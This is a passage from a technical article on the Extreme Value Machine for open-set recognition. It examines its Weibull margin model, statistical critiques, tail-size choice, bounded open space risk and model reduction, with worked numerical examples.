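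A kernel also has to be symmetric, and Ψ is not. Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, point out that the probability of anchor j under anchor i's curve generally differs from the probability of i under j's curve. If the example's anchor is at 0 on a line and its five other-class points are at −4 to −8, a second anchor of the same class at +4 is 8 to 12 units from those points. Its curve is therefore wider and steeper, with κ = 8.09 and λ = 5.31. The first anchor has an inclusion probability of 0.90 under the second anchor's curve, but the second has a probability of only 0.07 under the first anchor's curve.

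Ψ is also not a posterior probability in the usual sense, although Rudd and colleagues write it as one. Posterior probabilities add up to 1 across the possible classes, as the two in the lorry example do. The EVM's class values need not, and Koch and colleagues more accurately call them "unnormalized". An input far from all the anchors gets a value near 0 for every class, and an input where two classes overlap might get 0.8 for one and 0.75 for the other. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that the EVM also computes no separate probability for "unknown", so it rejects an input only when all the class values are low.

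A posterior would also depend on how common each class is and how densely its examples lie around the input, neither of which directly affects Ψ. Step 1 of the fit ignores the anchor's own class, so adding ten copies of an anchor would not change its curve or the class's maximum. Koch and colleagues count this as an advantage when some classes have far more examples than others. However, Ψ only measures where the input lies relative to the margins, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that nine out of ten inputs at that point belong to the class.

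An SVM has one margin per boundary, which is the width of the gap between two classes. The training points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position but carry little information about the rest of the class. The EVM instead estimates a separate distribution of margins around each training point, including points deep inside their class.

An SVM has a parameter C that controls how heavily training errors count, and thus how soft its margin is. Rudd and colleagues consider the tail size τ its closest counterpart in the EVM, since a larger tail lets each curve extend further among the points of other classes.

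### The fit in public code

The EVM package on PyPI follows the procedure closely. Its basic object models one class. The user supplies a tail size and either the points of that class and of all other classes or a matrix of the distances between them. A second object takes a list of classes and builds a model for each, using all the other classes as negatives. For a new input, the package returns either the probability from every anchor or the largest probability and the anchor that produced it. The user then applies the threshold.

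The package lets users set the distance multiplier, which defaults to 0.5. It uses cosine distance unless the user selects Euclidean distance, which the original paper's formulas use. It also keeps every anchor by default, but users can set a coverage threshold to remove redundant ones.

Günther and colleagues fitted the Weibull distributions with libMR, an older library by Boult, Scheirer and others that is also on PyPI. It has separate functions for fitting the high and low ends of a set of values, and the EVM needs the low end. Boult's laboratory later rewrote libMR to run on graphics processors and put it in a collection called VAST with the EVM. According to the collection's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *vast* entry, the new version's Weibull parameters can differ slightly from the old one's.

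Bisgin and colleagues used the VAST version with cosine distances. They tuned both the tail size and the multiplier, trying ten tail sizes from 10 to 1,000 and eight multipliers from 0.1 to 1.

Shifts can make fitted parameters differ between programs. The two-parameter Weibull in the formula for Ψ starts at zero. The version in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, has a third parameter that moves the starting point, and this parameter must stay at zero to reproduce the numbers in the example. libMR flips and translates data and accounts for these changes when it computes scores. A shift before the fit changes both κ and λ, so the values a library stores may not be the right ones for the printed formula.

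A shift inside the fitting library may explain why Rudd and colleagues report, in the original paper, fitted scales very close to 1 on both letters and ImageNet. They attribute this to the normalisation of the input data, which is hard to accept for ImageNet, where they used cosine distance. By the likelihood equations, λ always lies between the smallest and largest margins in the tail. Each margin is half a cosine distance, so it reaches 1 only if two feature vectors point in opposite directions, which is implausible for an anchor's nearest neighbours from other classes. A shift therefore seems a likelier cause than normalisation. If so, the published scales do not show how far the anchors' curves reach.

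## Whether extreme value theory justifies the margin model

Rudd and colleagues call the Weibull form of the inclusion function "statistically guaranteed" under minor assumptions about the data. Vignotto and Engelke (2020) dispute this in *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*. They argue that the EVM starts its curves at the wrong distance, fits them with the wrong limit theorem, and infers where unknown classes lie from the distances between known ones. The last objection matters most for accuracy, though it does not concern the theorem itself.

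### Where the margins begin

The EVM's Weibull curve has two parameters and starts at a distance of zero. This curve is the correct limit only if margin distances can come arbitrarily close to zero, which requires that other classes can produce points right next to the anchor. The proof of the Margin Distribution Theorem takes zero as the lower endpoint because distances cannot be negative, but the smallest possible margin may be well above zero. If a gap separates the anchor from all other classes, no margin can be smaller than half of that gap. Since every anchor gets a curve that starts at zero, Vignotto and Engelke conclude that the EVM rests on the implicit assumption that all classes occupy the same region and that no two are perfectly separated. This assumption is strange for a classifier and hard to verify on data.

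The five-point example shows how much the endpoint matters. If the five other-class points were 10 units farther from the anchor, at distances of 14 to 18, every margin would grow by 5, to 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9. A curve with an adjustable endpoint could start at 5 and keep its old κ of 4.87 and λ of 3.28. The EVM's curve has to start at zero, so the fit changes to κ = 12.9 and λ = 8.3.

| Distance from anchor | Ψ, other classes at 4 to 8 | Ψ, other classes at 14 to 18 | The same, with a curve that starts at 5 |
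|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.072 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.898 | 0.914 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.549 | 0.523 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last two columns differ by less than 0.03, so the wrong endpoint hardly changes which inputs the EVM accepts here. But κ no longer has its meaning from the theorem, where it describes how quickly margins become rarer towards their lower limit. Moving the points did not change that rate, yet κ rose from 4.87 to 12.9. A large κ may therefore only mean that the other classes are far away compared with their spread.

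The endpoint matters more when the data contain an error. If a mislabelled point lies at distance 1 from the anchor, it pushes the farthest point out of the tail, and the margins become 0.5, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Including the 0.5 flattens the whole fitted curve, to κ = 1.8 and λ = 6.9, which also extends it farther out. With δ = 0.05, the maximum distance at which the anchor accepts inputs rises from 9.1 to 12.6. In the original example, with the other classes at 4 to 8, the same error leaves this limit at 4.1.

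Rudd and colleagues list robustness to a few mislabelled points as a strength of the Weibull fit. But in *GHOST*, which Boult co-wrote, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) list sensitivity to outliers and mislabelled data among the main difficulties they had with the EVM and related models, and write that a single outlier can dominate a Weibull fit. The example supports them when classes are well separated and tails are very small. In a tail of 75 points, one error would affect the fit much less.

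The proof also needs more than boundedness to establish a Weibull limit. Vignotto and Engelke quote a lemma under which the limit is Weibull if and only if the probability of a value within ε of the bound shrinks like a power of ε, apart from slowly varying factors. If it shrinks like e^(−1/ε), which is faster than any power, the limit is Gumbel despite the bound. Statisticians combine the three families in one formula with a shape parameter ξ, which is zero for Gumbel, positive for Fréchet and negative for the Weibull type, where κ = −1/ξ.

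Neural-network features may well meet the condition. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits the highest cosine similarities from a frozen network and finds ξ = −0.39, which is of the Weibull type, while a Gumbel curve fits poorly. However, the fit is to a single aggregate tail, and the paper warns against concluding from it that a pure Weibull model suits every anchor.

### A shape set by the dimension

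If other classes do reach the anchor, theory supplies κ as well as the family of curves. Vignotto and Engelke prove this for the distance D between a fixed point x₀ and a random data point. Let f be the density of the data, continuous and positive at x₀, and let p be the number of features. For a small radius r, the probability that a data point falls within r of x₀ is the density times the volume of a ball:

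$$P(D < r) \approx f(x_0)\,\frac{\pi^{p/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}\,r^{p}$$

The density affects only the constant in front of r, and the power of r is always p, so ξ = −1/p and κ = p. In two dimensions, for example, doubling a small radius quadruples the chance of finding a point within it, whatever the data look like elsewhere.

Vignotto and Engelke apply the result to distances between a new input and the training data, but the calculation also holds for distances between an anchor and the points of other classes. On the letters dataset, which has 16 features, κ should then be 16 for every anchor. For cosine distances between 4,096-entry vectors, κ should be about 2,048, because cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle, and this halves the exponent. If the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, as deep features may, the dimension of that surface replaces p.

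Rudd and colleagues found instead that κ varied widely within each dataset. Gaps of different widths between classes would produce such variation, because a gap alone raises κ, as in the shifted example. Tails that extend beyond the small radii for which the formula holds would also produce it.

The result also weakens an argument for fitting κ at all. When Rudd and colleagues fixed κ at 1 or 2 on the letters, open-set recognition failed. But if theory predicts 16 there, 1 and 2 were poor candidates. The failure shows that very gradual curves do not work on this dataset. It does not show that each anchor needs its own κ, because Rudd and colleagues report no run with κ fixed at 16 or at a typical fitted value.

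### One smallest margin or many

The Fisher-Tippett theorem describes the distribution of the single smallest margin. Rudd and colleagues want this distribution because a different sample of the data would have produced a different closest other-class point. Estimating it directly takes many observations of a smallest margin. Zhang and Patel (2017) explain in *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* that this requires splitting the data into parts and taking the extreme value of each. The EVM instead fits the Weibull to the τ smallest margins from one undivided sample.

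For all the values beyond a threshold, a different result applies, the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem. If a quantity satisfies the conditions for one of the three limits, the amount y by which it exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ is a scale. Vignotto and Engelke object that the EVM's fit calls for this distribution. With margins below a threshold u and a lower endpoint of zero, it reduces to a power law:

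$$P(m \le x \mid m \le u) = \left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{\kappa}$$

In theory the two approaches share the same κ. The EVM's procedure does not recover it, however. Suppose a very long tail follows the power law exactly, with exponent p. The likelihood equation for the fitted Weibull shape then becomes

$$\frac{p}{\kappa} + \frac{p}{p+\kappa} = 1$$

and its solution is κ = 1.62p. (The factor is the golden ratio.) Even if the endpoint really is zero, the fitted shape is therefore 62% too high, and more data do not correct it.

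The EVM's fitted scale is also too large, because a typical member of the tail is larger than its smallest member. With τ = 75 in two dimensions, the smallest margin has a Weibull scale of about 0.12u, whereas the EVM's fit gives about 0.74u. In 16 dimensions, the scales are 0.76u and 0.96u. The inclusion function therefore extends farther than the distribution in the theorem, especially in low dimensions.

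Switching to the GPD would not change much in the five-point example. With the sixth margin, 4.5, as the threshold, the power law has an exponent of 2.3 and gives inclusion probabilities of 0.85, 0.61 and 0.24 at distances 2, 3 and 4, compared with 0.91, 0.52 and 0.07 from the Weibull. With δ = 0.05, the anchor accepts inputs up to a distance of 4.4 instead of 4.1. The objection therefore removes the guarantee, but it does not show that the classifier works badly.

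Rudd and colleagues mention the other theorem in a footnote but do not explain why they did not use it. Boult later switched to the GPD. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, fits a GPD to a network's highest class score divided by the length of the feature vector. The paper attributes the limited practical success of earlier Weibull methods, including the EVM, to the difficulty of choosing their parameters, not to a flaw in the theory.

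The loss of the guarantee would matter less if Weibull fits clearly outperformed simpler rules, but in a related design they did not. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) compares two ways of rejecting inputs using the same features: a Weibull fitted to distances from each class mean, and a plain threshold on the distance to the nearest mean. The threshold did better in experiments on digits, clothing and small photographs. However, those Weibulls model the distances of a class's own members from the class mean, so the comparison is only weak evidence about Weibulls fitted to distances to points in other classes.

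### Isolated classes accept more

The first two columns of Ψ in the table show a larger problem. Only the other classes have moved between them, while the anchor and its own class are the same, yet with δ = 0.05 the anchor accepts inputs up to a distance of 9.1 instead of 4.1. This multiplies the accepted area by 4.9 in two dimensions and the accepted volume by about 300,000 in 16 dimensions. An input from an unknown class at a distance of 7 has an inclusion probability of practically zero in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

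Vignotto and Engelke consider the EVM's most important drawback to be that it gives a "non-justified premium" to classes that lie far from the others. They argue that the EVM should not accept an input as class A merely because the input is much closer to A than class B is, since a new class may also lie closer to A than B does. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) repeats the criticism and ranks it above the difficulty of choosing a threshold.

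Vignotto and Engelke demonstrated the failure in a simulation. They drew 600 training points from three two-dimensional normal distributions, one for each known class, and 800 test points from those classes and a fourth, unknown class. The unknown class was well separated from the known ones, but it was closer to one of them than the other known classes were. To avoid choosing a threshold, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The EVM, with τ = 20, reached 0.853, while their own two classifiers reached 0.997 and 0.999. Other tail sizes gave similar results.

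The unknown class in the simulation was placed by hand, so the result proves that the failure can occur in an easy problem but not that it is common. A rough estimate is possible if known and unknown classes are drawn at random from the same pool, because every other class is then equally likely to be the nearest neighbour of a given known class. With 15 known and 11 unknown letters, the nearest neighbour of a known letter is an unknown one with probability 11/25, or 44%. With 1,000 known classes and 11 unknown ones, the probability is about 1%.

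These figures are not error rates, because the nearest class may still be too far away for the EVM to accept it. They do suggest that the problem should shrink as the number of known classes grows, but not if the unknown classes come from an entirely different source.

### Two classifiers that ignore the distances between classes

Vignotto and Engelke's alternatives pool the training data from all known classes and compare a new input with it. They test only whether the input belongs to a known class, so a separate classifier is needed to identify which one.

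The GPD classifier relies on the result about dimension. It finds the k + 1 training points nearest to the input, at distances D₁ to D_(k+1), and estimates the shape as

$$\hat{\xi} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{D_i}{D_{k+1}}$$

For an input inside the region that the training data occupy, p times this estimate is close to −1. For an input well outside, the distances to the nearest training points are almost equal, so their ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is close to zero. Suppose that in two dimensions the five nearest points lie at distances 1, 1.4, 1.7, 2 and 2.2. With k = 4, p times the estimate is −0.80. Adding 100 to every distance changes it to −0.01. The classifier rejects an input when p times the estimate exceeds a threshold.

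An input may also lie inside the region but in a part where known examples are very rare. The classifier therefore estimates the radius of a ball around the input that would contain 1/n of the training distribution, where n is the number of training points. The fitted tail gives this radius as D_(k+1) times k to the power of the estimated shape. A large radius means a low density, so the classifier rejects the input if the radius exceeds a second threshold. To set both thresholds, the user treats each training point in turn as a new input and picks values that would reject at most a chosen share of the training points, say 5%.

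The other alternative, the GEV classifier, uses the generalised extreme value distribution, which combines the three families in one formula. It measures the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in the training set and fits a single distribution to the negatives of these distances. It labels a new input unknown if the distance to the nearest training point is implausibly large under the fitted distribution. The method doesn't need a tail size. Vignotto and Engelke call it heuristic because the nearest-neighbour distances are not quite independent, and because the theorem assumes that all distances are measured from one fixed point, while the classifier measures each from a different random point.

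Neither method favors isolated classes, but if one class dominates the pooled data, the thresholds may suit the other classes badly. In the preprint, Vignotto and Engelke suggest training a separate GPD classifier for each class in that case and rejecting a point only if every classifier rejects it.

Another advantage of the GPD and GEV classifiers is that they can be trained on a single known class. The EVM cannot, because it needs points from other classes to measure margins. Vignotto and Engelke used a medical dataset that describes 6,666 healthy people and 250 patients with an underactive thyroid by 21 features. They trained on healthy people only and tested on the 250 patients and 250 other healthy people. The GPD classifier reached an AUC of 0.931, the GEV classifier 0.897, and a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around a single class, 0.912. The GPD result is somewhat inflated,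 because they tried five values of k and kept the one with the best ROC curve. They chose the SVM's settings the same way.

All these experiments use between 2 and 21 features. With 4,096 dimensions the expected shape is −0.0002, so even an input in the middle of the data would be almost equally far from each of its nearest neighbours. The test could then work only if the features occupy far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Vignotto and Engelke left image features, such as those from ImageNet, for later work.

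### Tuning without unknown classes

Statisticians usually fix the share of known inputs that a test may wrongly reject and derive the rejection threshold from it. Vignotto and Engelke object that the EVM comes with no such procedure for setting its threshold δ. A user can easily add one by holding back some known examples and choosing δ so that the EVM accepts 95% of them, but the user still won't know how many unknown inputs the EVM will accept.

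Rudd and colleagues use cross-class validation, which leaves out some known classes and treats them as unknown. Vignotto and Engelke warn that this can be misleading because known classes "convey no information on the abnormal ones", where "abnormal" means unknown.

This is too strong as a general statement. If the known letters are picked at random from the alphabet, an omitted known letter is as good a stand-in for an unknown one as any. In use, though, unknown inputs are seldom chosen from the same pool as the known classes. A camera trained on ten kinds of vehicle may record an eleventh kind or a cow, and leaving out one kind of vehicle at a time prepares it only for the eleventh kind.

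Larger-scale results give the warning some support. Bisgin and colleagues tested several methods, including the EVM, on three divisions of ImageNet that differed in how similar the known and unknown classes were. Most methods rejected new images of the negative classes well but did poorly on classes absent from training, especially in the harder divisions. A system tuned on stand-ins for unknown classes can therefore seem better at rejecting unknowns than it is, even when the stand-ins are real photographs from the same collection.

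### Choosing the tail size

Rudd and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the variation in the EVM's performance to the tail size τ, but acknowledge that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose it. The theory requires τ to grow with the number of data points while its share of them shrinks towards zero, which does not determine its value for any one dataset. The estimates are noisy when τ is small, but a large τ includes distances for which the limit is a bad approximation.

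Cross-class validation selected τ = 75 for the letters. In Rudd and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, it led to τ = 33,998, about half of the 64,817 training points in the first batch. (They searched values up to 32,000 on two thirds of that batch and multiplied the result by 1.5.) Half of the data is not a tail in any ordinary sense. A Weibull curve may still fit the lower half of a set of distances well, but no theorem about extremes guarantees that it will.

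Rudd and colleagues admit that the number is surprising. They argue that a space with more dimensions has more directions in which boundary points can lie, so τ should be judged per dimension and per class. For ImageNet, 33,998 divided by 4,096 dimensions and 50 classes is 0.17. They report the same 0.17 for the letters, but the open-set test trains on 15 letters, and 75/(16 × 15) is 0.31. Dividing by all 26 letters gives 0.18, which is close to the reported value, but 11 of those letters are unknown during training.

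Even an exact match would be weak evidence, because it would rest on two datasets and on a ratio that was chosen after both results were seen and is not derived from the theory.

The result about dimension gives a better argument. Under the power law, the τ-th nearest other-class point is roughly τ^(1/κ) times as far away as the nearest. With κ = 2, the 75th point is almost nine times as far. With κ = 16 it is only 1.3 times as far, and with κ = 2,048 the 33,998th point is only 0.5% farther than the first. A huge tail would then do little harm, because nearly all the points in it would be at the same distance. However, the power law describes small distances and need not hold for half of the data, and deep features probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries.

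With the GPD, the threshold can be chosen more systematically. *C2AE* (2019), another open-set method, uses the mean excess function, the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it. For a GPD this average changes linearly with the threshold, so one can look for the point beyond which the plot becomes straight. The same could be done for each anchor in the EVM, with some extra computation. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz and colleagues removed the tail size altogether by modeling each feature within each class as a normal distribution, which uses all the correctly classified training examples instead of the most extreme ones.

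### The open-set test on letters

The Letter dataset contains 20,000 examples of the 26 letters, 15,000 of them for training. In the open-set test that Scheirer, Jain and Boult designed for the W-SVM, the classifier trains only on 15 randomly chosen letters, which are the known classes. The test set starts with the same 15 letters, and the other 11 are added in stages. Rudd and colleagues repeated this 20 times and averaged the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

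The EVM did about as well as the W-SVM, then the best published method on this test. Rudd and colleagues say the W-SVM did slightly better, but note that it needs two SVMs per class, while the EVM kept fewer than half of its training points. Both methods lost accuracy slowly as unknown letters were added. A nearest-neighbour classifier with calibrated probabilities and an ordinary SVM with sigmoid probabilities lost accuracy much faster. These results are reasonable evidence that the EVM works as a classifier, whether or not the theorem justifies its margin model.

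The absolute scores are probably too favourable, because the threshold rule that Rudd and colleagues reused from the W-SVM needs the number of classes in the test, which no user would know. The rule raises the threshold δ as unknown letters make the test harder. With no unknown letters, δ is 0 and the classifier accepts everything, which is correct for that test. With 5 unknown letters δ is 0.04, and with all 11 it is 0.07.

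Vignotto and Engelke ran the test again with the same threshold rule. They kept τ = 75 for the EVM and used k = 22 for the GPD classifier, about 0.25% of the training points. The GPD classifier did best, and the GEV classifier was competitive despite having nothing to tune. All three methods based on extreme values beat the one-class SVM and Isolation Forest, which looks for points that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The unknown letters come from the same alphabet as the known ones, which favours a classifier that learns from the distances between known classes, as the EVM does. The EVM still did worse than the GPD classifier, which ignores those distances.

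The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Vignotto and Engelke's F-measure treats unknown inputs as the positives, so a method scores well if it detects the unknown letters and rarely labels known letters as unknown. The EVM can also tell an A from a B, which the GPD classifier cannot do on its own, but this ability does not raise its score.

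## What bounded open space risk guarantees

Rudd and colleagues also claim that the EVM manages open space risk, the share of the accepted region that lies far from any training data. The objections to the Weibull limit do not affect this claim, because its proof requires only that the inclusion function Ψ falls to zero as the distance from the anchor grows.

### The acceptance radius

An anchor accepts an input at distance d if exp(−(d/λ)^κ) is at least δ. Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

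$$d \le r_i(\delta) = \lambda_i\,(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

Each anchor therefore accepts a ball of radius r_i(δ). An input gets a known label if at least one anchor accepts it, so the model accepts a finite union of balls, which has finite volume. Averaging the k largest values of Ψ cannot enlarge this region, because the average reaches δ only if the largest value does.

The argument fails only at δ = 0, the openness rule's threshold for a test without unknown classes, where the radius is infinite.

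In the example with five other-class points at distances 4 to 8, κ is 4.87 and λ is 3.28. The last two columns of the table compare the volume of the ball with its volume at δ = 0.9.

| δ | Acceptance radius | Relative volume, 2 features | Relative volume, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.07 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.04 | 2.2 | 490 |
| 0.3 | 3.41 | 2.7 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.11 | 4.0 | 60,000 |
| 0.005 | 4.62 | 5.0 | 390,000 |

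At δ = 0.05 the ball already contains the nearest other-class point, at distance 4.

### Compact abating probabilities

Scheirer and colleagues had already built the W-SVM on the compact abating probability (CAP), which falls with distance from known data. Thresholding a CAP gives a region that is closed and finite in extent, which is what "compact" means in mathematics.

The 2015 preprint of the EVM paper gives a two-step proof that the EVM manages open space risk. Each Ψ is a CAP model because it decreases with distance, and thresholding the maximum of several CAP models also manages open space risk. The first step is slightly incomplete, because a curve that kept decreasing from 1 towards a limit of 0.5 would accept the whole space at a threshold of δ = 0.3. Ψ avoids this problem because it approaches zero as distance grows.

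Bendale and Boult proved the second step in their paper on Nearest Non-Outlier, as part of a more general result about weighted sums of CAP models. Each model has a cutoff at which it accepts only a compact region containing no open space. A finite union of compact regions is compact, so a strict enough threshold on the sum brings the risk down to any chosen level, including zero. The EVM's maximum is an easier case because small values can't add up as they do in a sum. If 1,000 anchors at the same place all had the example's curve, the sum of their Ψ values would stay above 0.05 out to a distance of 5.25, compared with 4.11 for the maximum.

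If open space begins at distance r from the training points, the EVM has zero open space risk only when no ball has a radius larger than r, so δ must be at least exp(−(r/λ_i)^κ_i) for every anchor. With r = 2, δ must be at least 0.914 for the example's anchor. Suppose this anchor is the only training point of its class and the user sets δ to 0.05 instead. Its ball then has radius 4.11, and the open space risk with p features is 1 − (2/4.11)^p, which is 0.76 in two dimensions and 0.99999 in 16.

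A bounded open space risk can still be almost as high as a linear classifier's. The ratio that defines open space risk cannot exceed 1 for any classifier, so a bound on the ratio alone would add no information. The proofs establish that the accepted volume is finite and that some threshold removes the risk, but not that the risk is low at the threshold in use.

Nearest Non-Outlier measures distances after a linear map into fewer dimensions, so a ball in the smaller space corresponds to a cylinder in the original one that extends infinitely in every direction the map discards. Bendale and Boult get a finite volume by counting only the part of the cylinder inside a large ball around the data. They acknowledge that the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

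Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove that a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function kernel accepts a bounded region if and only if its bias term b is negative. This is because the kernel values approach zero far from all support vectors, so the SVM's score approaches b. Training can produce a bias of either sign, whereas the corresponding quantity in the EVM is −δ, which is negative whenever the user sets a positive threshold δ.

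The EVM accepts a bounded region because it applies its Weibull curves directly to distances from training points. Fitting an extreme value distribution does not by itself guarantee a bounded region. Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that the P_I-SVM, an earlier method that fits Weibull curves to SVM scores, can accept an unbounded region if b falls among the scores used in the fit. They attribute the W-SVM's bounded region to its one-class SVM rather than its Weibull curves.

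### How large a finite region can be

The likelihood equations set a minimum size for each ball. Because λ is never smaller than the smallest margin, Ψ at that margin is at least e⁻¹, or about 0.37. With any threshold below 0.37, every anchor therefore accepts inputs beyond the halfway point to its nearest other-class neighbour. The thresholds that Rudd and colleagues searched for ImageNet, from 0.05 to 0.3, are all below 0.37.

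The preprint had a rule that should have prevented this. It set the tail size to the largest value, up to a maximum, that kept Ψ at the nearest margin below 0.005. A plain maximum-likelihood fit to the margins can never meet that condition, though the preprint used a modified version of the libMR library, which may have behaved differently. The later version of the paper dropped the rule.

There is no ceiling that holds for every dataset. If all distances double, so does the acceptance radius.

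A lower shape parameter κ also makes the ball larger. At δ = 0.05, the radius is 1.12λ for κ = 10, 1.73λ for κ = 2 and 3.0λ for κ = 1.

How much this matters in high dimensions depends on whether κ grows with the number of features. In p dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power p, which here is λ^p times (−ln δ)^(p/κ). In 16 dimensions with κ = 4.87, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies the volume by 20. If κ were 16, as the theory predicts when other classes reach the anchor, the same change would multiply it by only 2.5, and this would hold in any dimension if κ equalled p. The volume would still depend on λ^p, so in 16 dimensions a class whose neighbours are 10% farther away would get 4.6 times the volume.

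### Cosine distance

The formula for the acceptance radius r also holds for cosine distance, but the accepted region is a cone with its tip at the origin instead of a ball. An anchor accepts every vector whose angle to it is at most arccos(1 − r), whatever the vector's length, so the region has infinite volume for any r above zero. The EVM that Rudd and colleagues tested on ImageNet therefore has an unbounded accepted region in its 4,096-dimensional feature space. This follows from the definition of cosine distance; Rudd and colleagues do not state it. They write in their preprint that the method suits any metric, but cosine distance is not a metric, because two different vectors can be at distance zero.

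Scaling every vector to length 1 leaves cosine distances unchanged and turns the cones into caps on a sphere, which have finite area. But the whole sphere also has finite area, so a classifier that accepted every input would also have bounded open space risk. On the sphere, only the share of the area that the caps cover can show how strictly a classifier limits what it accepts.

Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, which can carry information about unknown inputs. In the OpenMax paper, Bendale and Boult found that some of a network's class-score vectors for images from unknown classes were close to the average vector of a known class but had low values overall. They suggest that the unknown class may resemble the known one, or that the object may be too small in the image. An EVM with cosine distance gives a scaled-down copy of a feature vector the same Ψ as the original. The tip of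 the cone probably matters more than its infinite end, since a network rarely produces enormous feature vectors but may well produce small ones. OpenMax used a weighted combination of Euclidean and cosine distance in its main experiments.

Even with Euclidean distance, the bound applies to feature vectors, not to the images they come from. For OpenMax, whose proof also relies on CAP models, Bendale and Boult claim to manage open space risk only "as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for the vector of class scores. They chose this space hoping that images that fool the network would be outliers there. Whether unfamiliar images land far from familiar ones depends on the network, and no property of Ψ can ensure that they do.

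### After an update

Adding a class to a trained EVM adds a finite number of anchors and refits some of the old ones, so the accepted region is still a finite union of balls. But each update can increase the region's volume, and no fixed bound on that volume holds over an unlimited number of updates.

New data from other classes can expand an existing acceptance ball. Koch and colleagues draw a sphere around each anchor through the farthest point in its tail. They refit the anchor's model only when a new other-class point falls inside this sphere, which then shrinks. In the earlier example, the other-class points lie at distances 14 to 18. Adding one at distance 1 reduces the sphere's radius from 18 to 17 but increases the acceptance radius at δ = 0.05 from 9.1 to 12.6.

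Discarding redundant training points can at first only shrink the accepted region, because it removes each discarded anchor's ball. But the discarded points also served as negatives for other classes, and later refitting without them can enlarge the region. Suppose reduction removes the other-class points at distances 4, 5 and 6 in the original example, and an update then refits the anchor to the five nearest that remain, at distances 7 to 11. The new fit has κ = 7.3 and λ = 4.8, and the acceptance radius rises from 4.11 to 5.58. The anchor now accepts inputs at distance 5, where another class had a training point. In 16 dimensions, its ball has about 135 times its former volume. Koch and colleagues accordingly claim that their partial refitting gives the same model as full retraining only if there is no reduction.

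### Accepted volume and error rate

A user who worries about unknown inputs wants to know how many of them the classifier will accept. If A is the accepted region and p_U is the probability density of unknown inputs, this rate is

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{unknown}) = \int_A p_U(x)\,dx$$

The integral can be as large as 1 even when A has finite volume. If an unknown class lies entirely within distance 3 of the example's anchor, the EVM with δ = 0.05 accepts every member. A classifier with an infinite accepted region makes no such errors if all unknown inputs fall outside that region. The EVM's guarantee covers only A, so limiting the error rate also requires an assumption about p_U.

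*Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) separates the two kinds of result for a related family of classifiers. Each classifier fixes one prototype point per class and accepts an input if its distance to the nearest prototype is at most θ times its average distance to the others. For any set of distinct prototypes and any θ between 0 and 1, the accepted region is compact and lies inside a union of balls. This result requires no assumption about unknown inputs.

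Their bound on the error rate does require one. It applies to prototypes of equal length that sum to zero, with every feature vector scaled to that length. With C classes and d dimensions, the probability of accepting an unknown input is at most

$$C\,e^{-(d-1)t^2/2} + C\,\varepsilon, \qquad t = \frac{1-\theta^2}{1+\theta^2/(C-1)}$$

where ε measures how far the directions of unknown feature vectors depart from a uniform spread over the sphere. For 10 classes, 128 dimensions and θ = 0.5, the first term is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1, and at ε = 0.1 the bound is useless. The assumption about unknown inputs thus does nearly all the work. Sharma and Mourya warn that ε can be substantial, because unknown inputs may concentrate along a few directions that the network learned from the known classes.

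The same reasoning applies to an EVM with cosine distance. Suppose each of the 64,817 training points in the first ImageNet batch accepted inputs up to a cosine distance of 0.5, which is an angle of 60°. If unknown inputs pointed in uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance of accepting one would be below 10⁻²¹⁷. The vectors of real unknown images do not point in random directions. For example, Bendale and Boult expect a shark of an unfamiliar species to produce a vector close to those of the known sharks, perhaps too close for OpenMax to reject.

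A compact accepted region did not lead to good rejection in Sharma and Mourya's own experiments either. On small photographs and medical images, the distance ratio, which provably gives a compact accepted region, typically did worse than nearest-neighbour scores and scores computed from the network's class outputs.

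## Reducing the model by set cover

An EVM that keeps every anchor stores the whole training set and compares each new input with all of it. Many anchors add little because a neighbour of the same class would give nearly the same answer. Rudd and colleagues therefore discard redundant anchors after the fit and keep the rest as extreme vectors.

### Redundant points

The user sets a coverage threshold ς. A point x_i covers another point x_j of the same class if Ψ(x_i, x_j) ≥ ς, and the model can then drop x_j as long as it keeps x_i. Rudd and colleagues used ς = 0.5 in their main experiments, reasoning that a point is redundant if it has a better than even chance of lying inside another's margin. An anchor covers every point of its class within a radius of λ(−ln ς)^(1/κ), which is the formula for the acceptance radius with ς in place of δ.

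Coverage need not be mutual, because Ψ is not symmetric. In the earlier example of two anchors at 0 and +4, with the other classes at −4 to −8, the anchor at +4 makes the one at 0 redundant at ς = 0.5, but not the other way round. Points far from other classes have wide curves and cover many others, so the reduction tends to keep them and drop the points nearest the other classes, which is roughly the opposite of what a support vector machine does.

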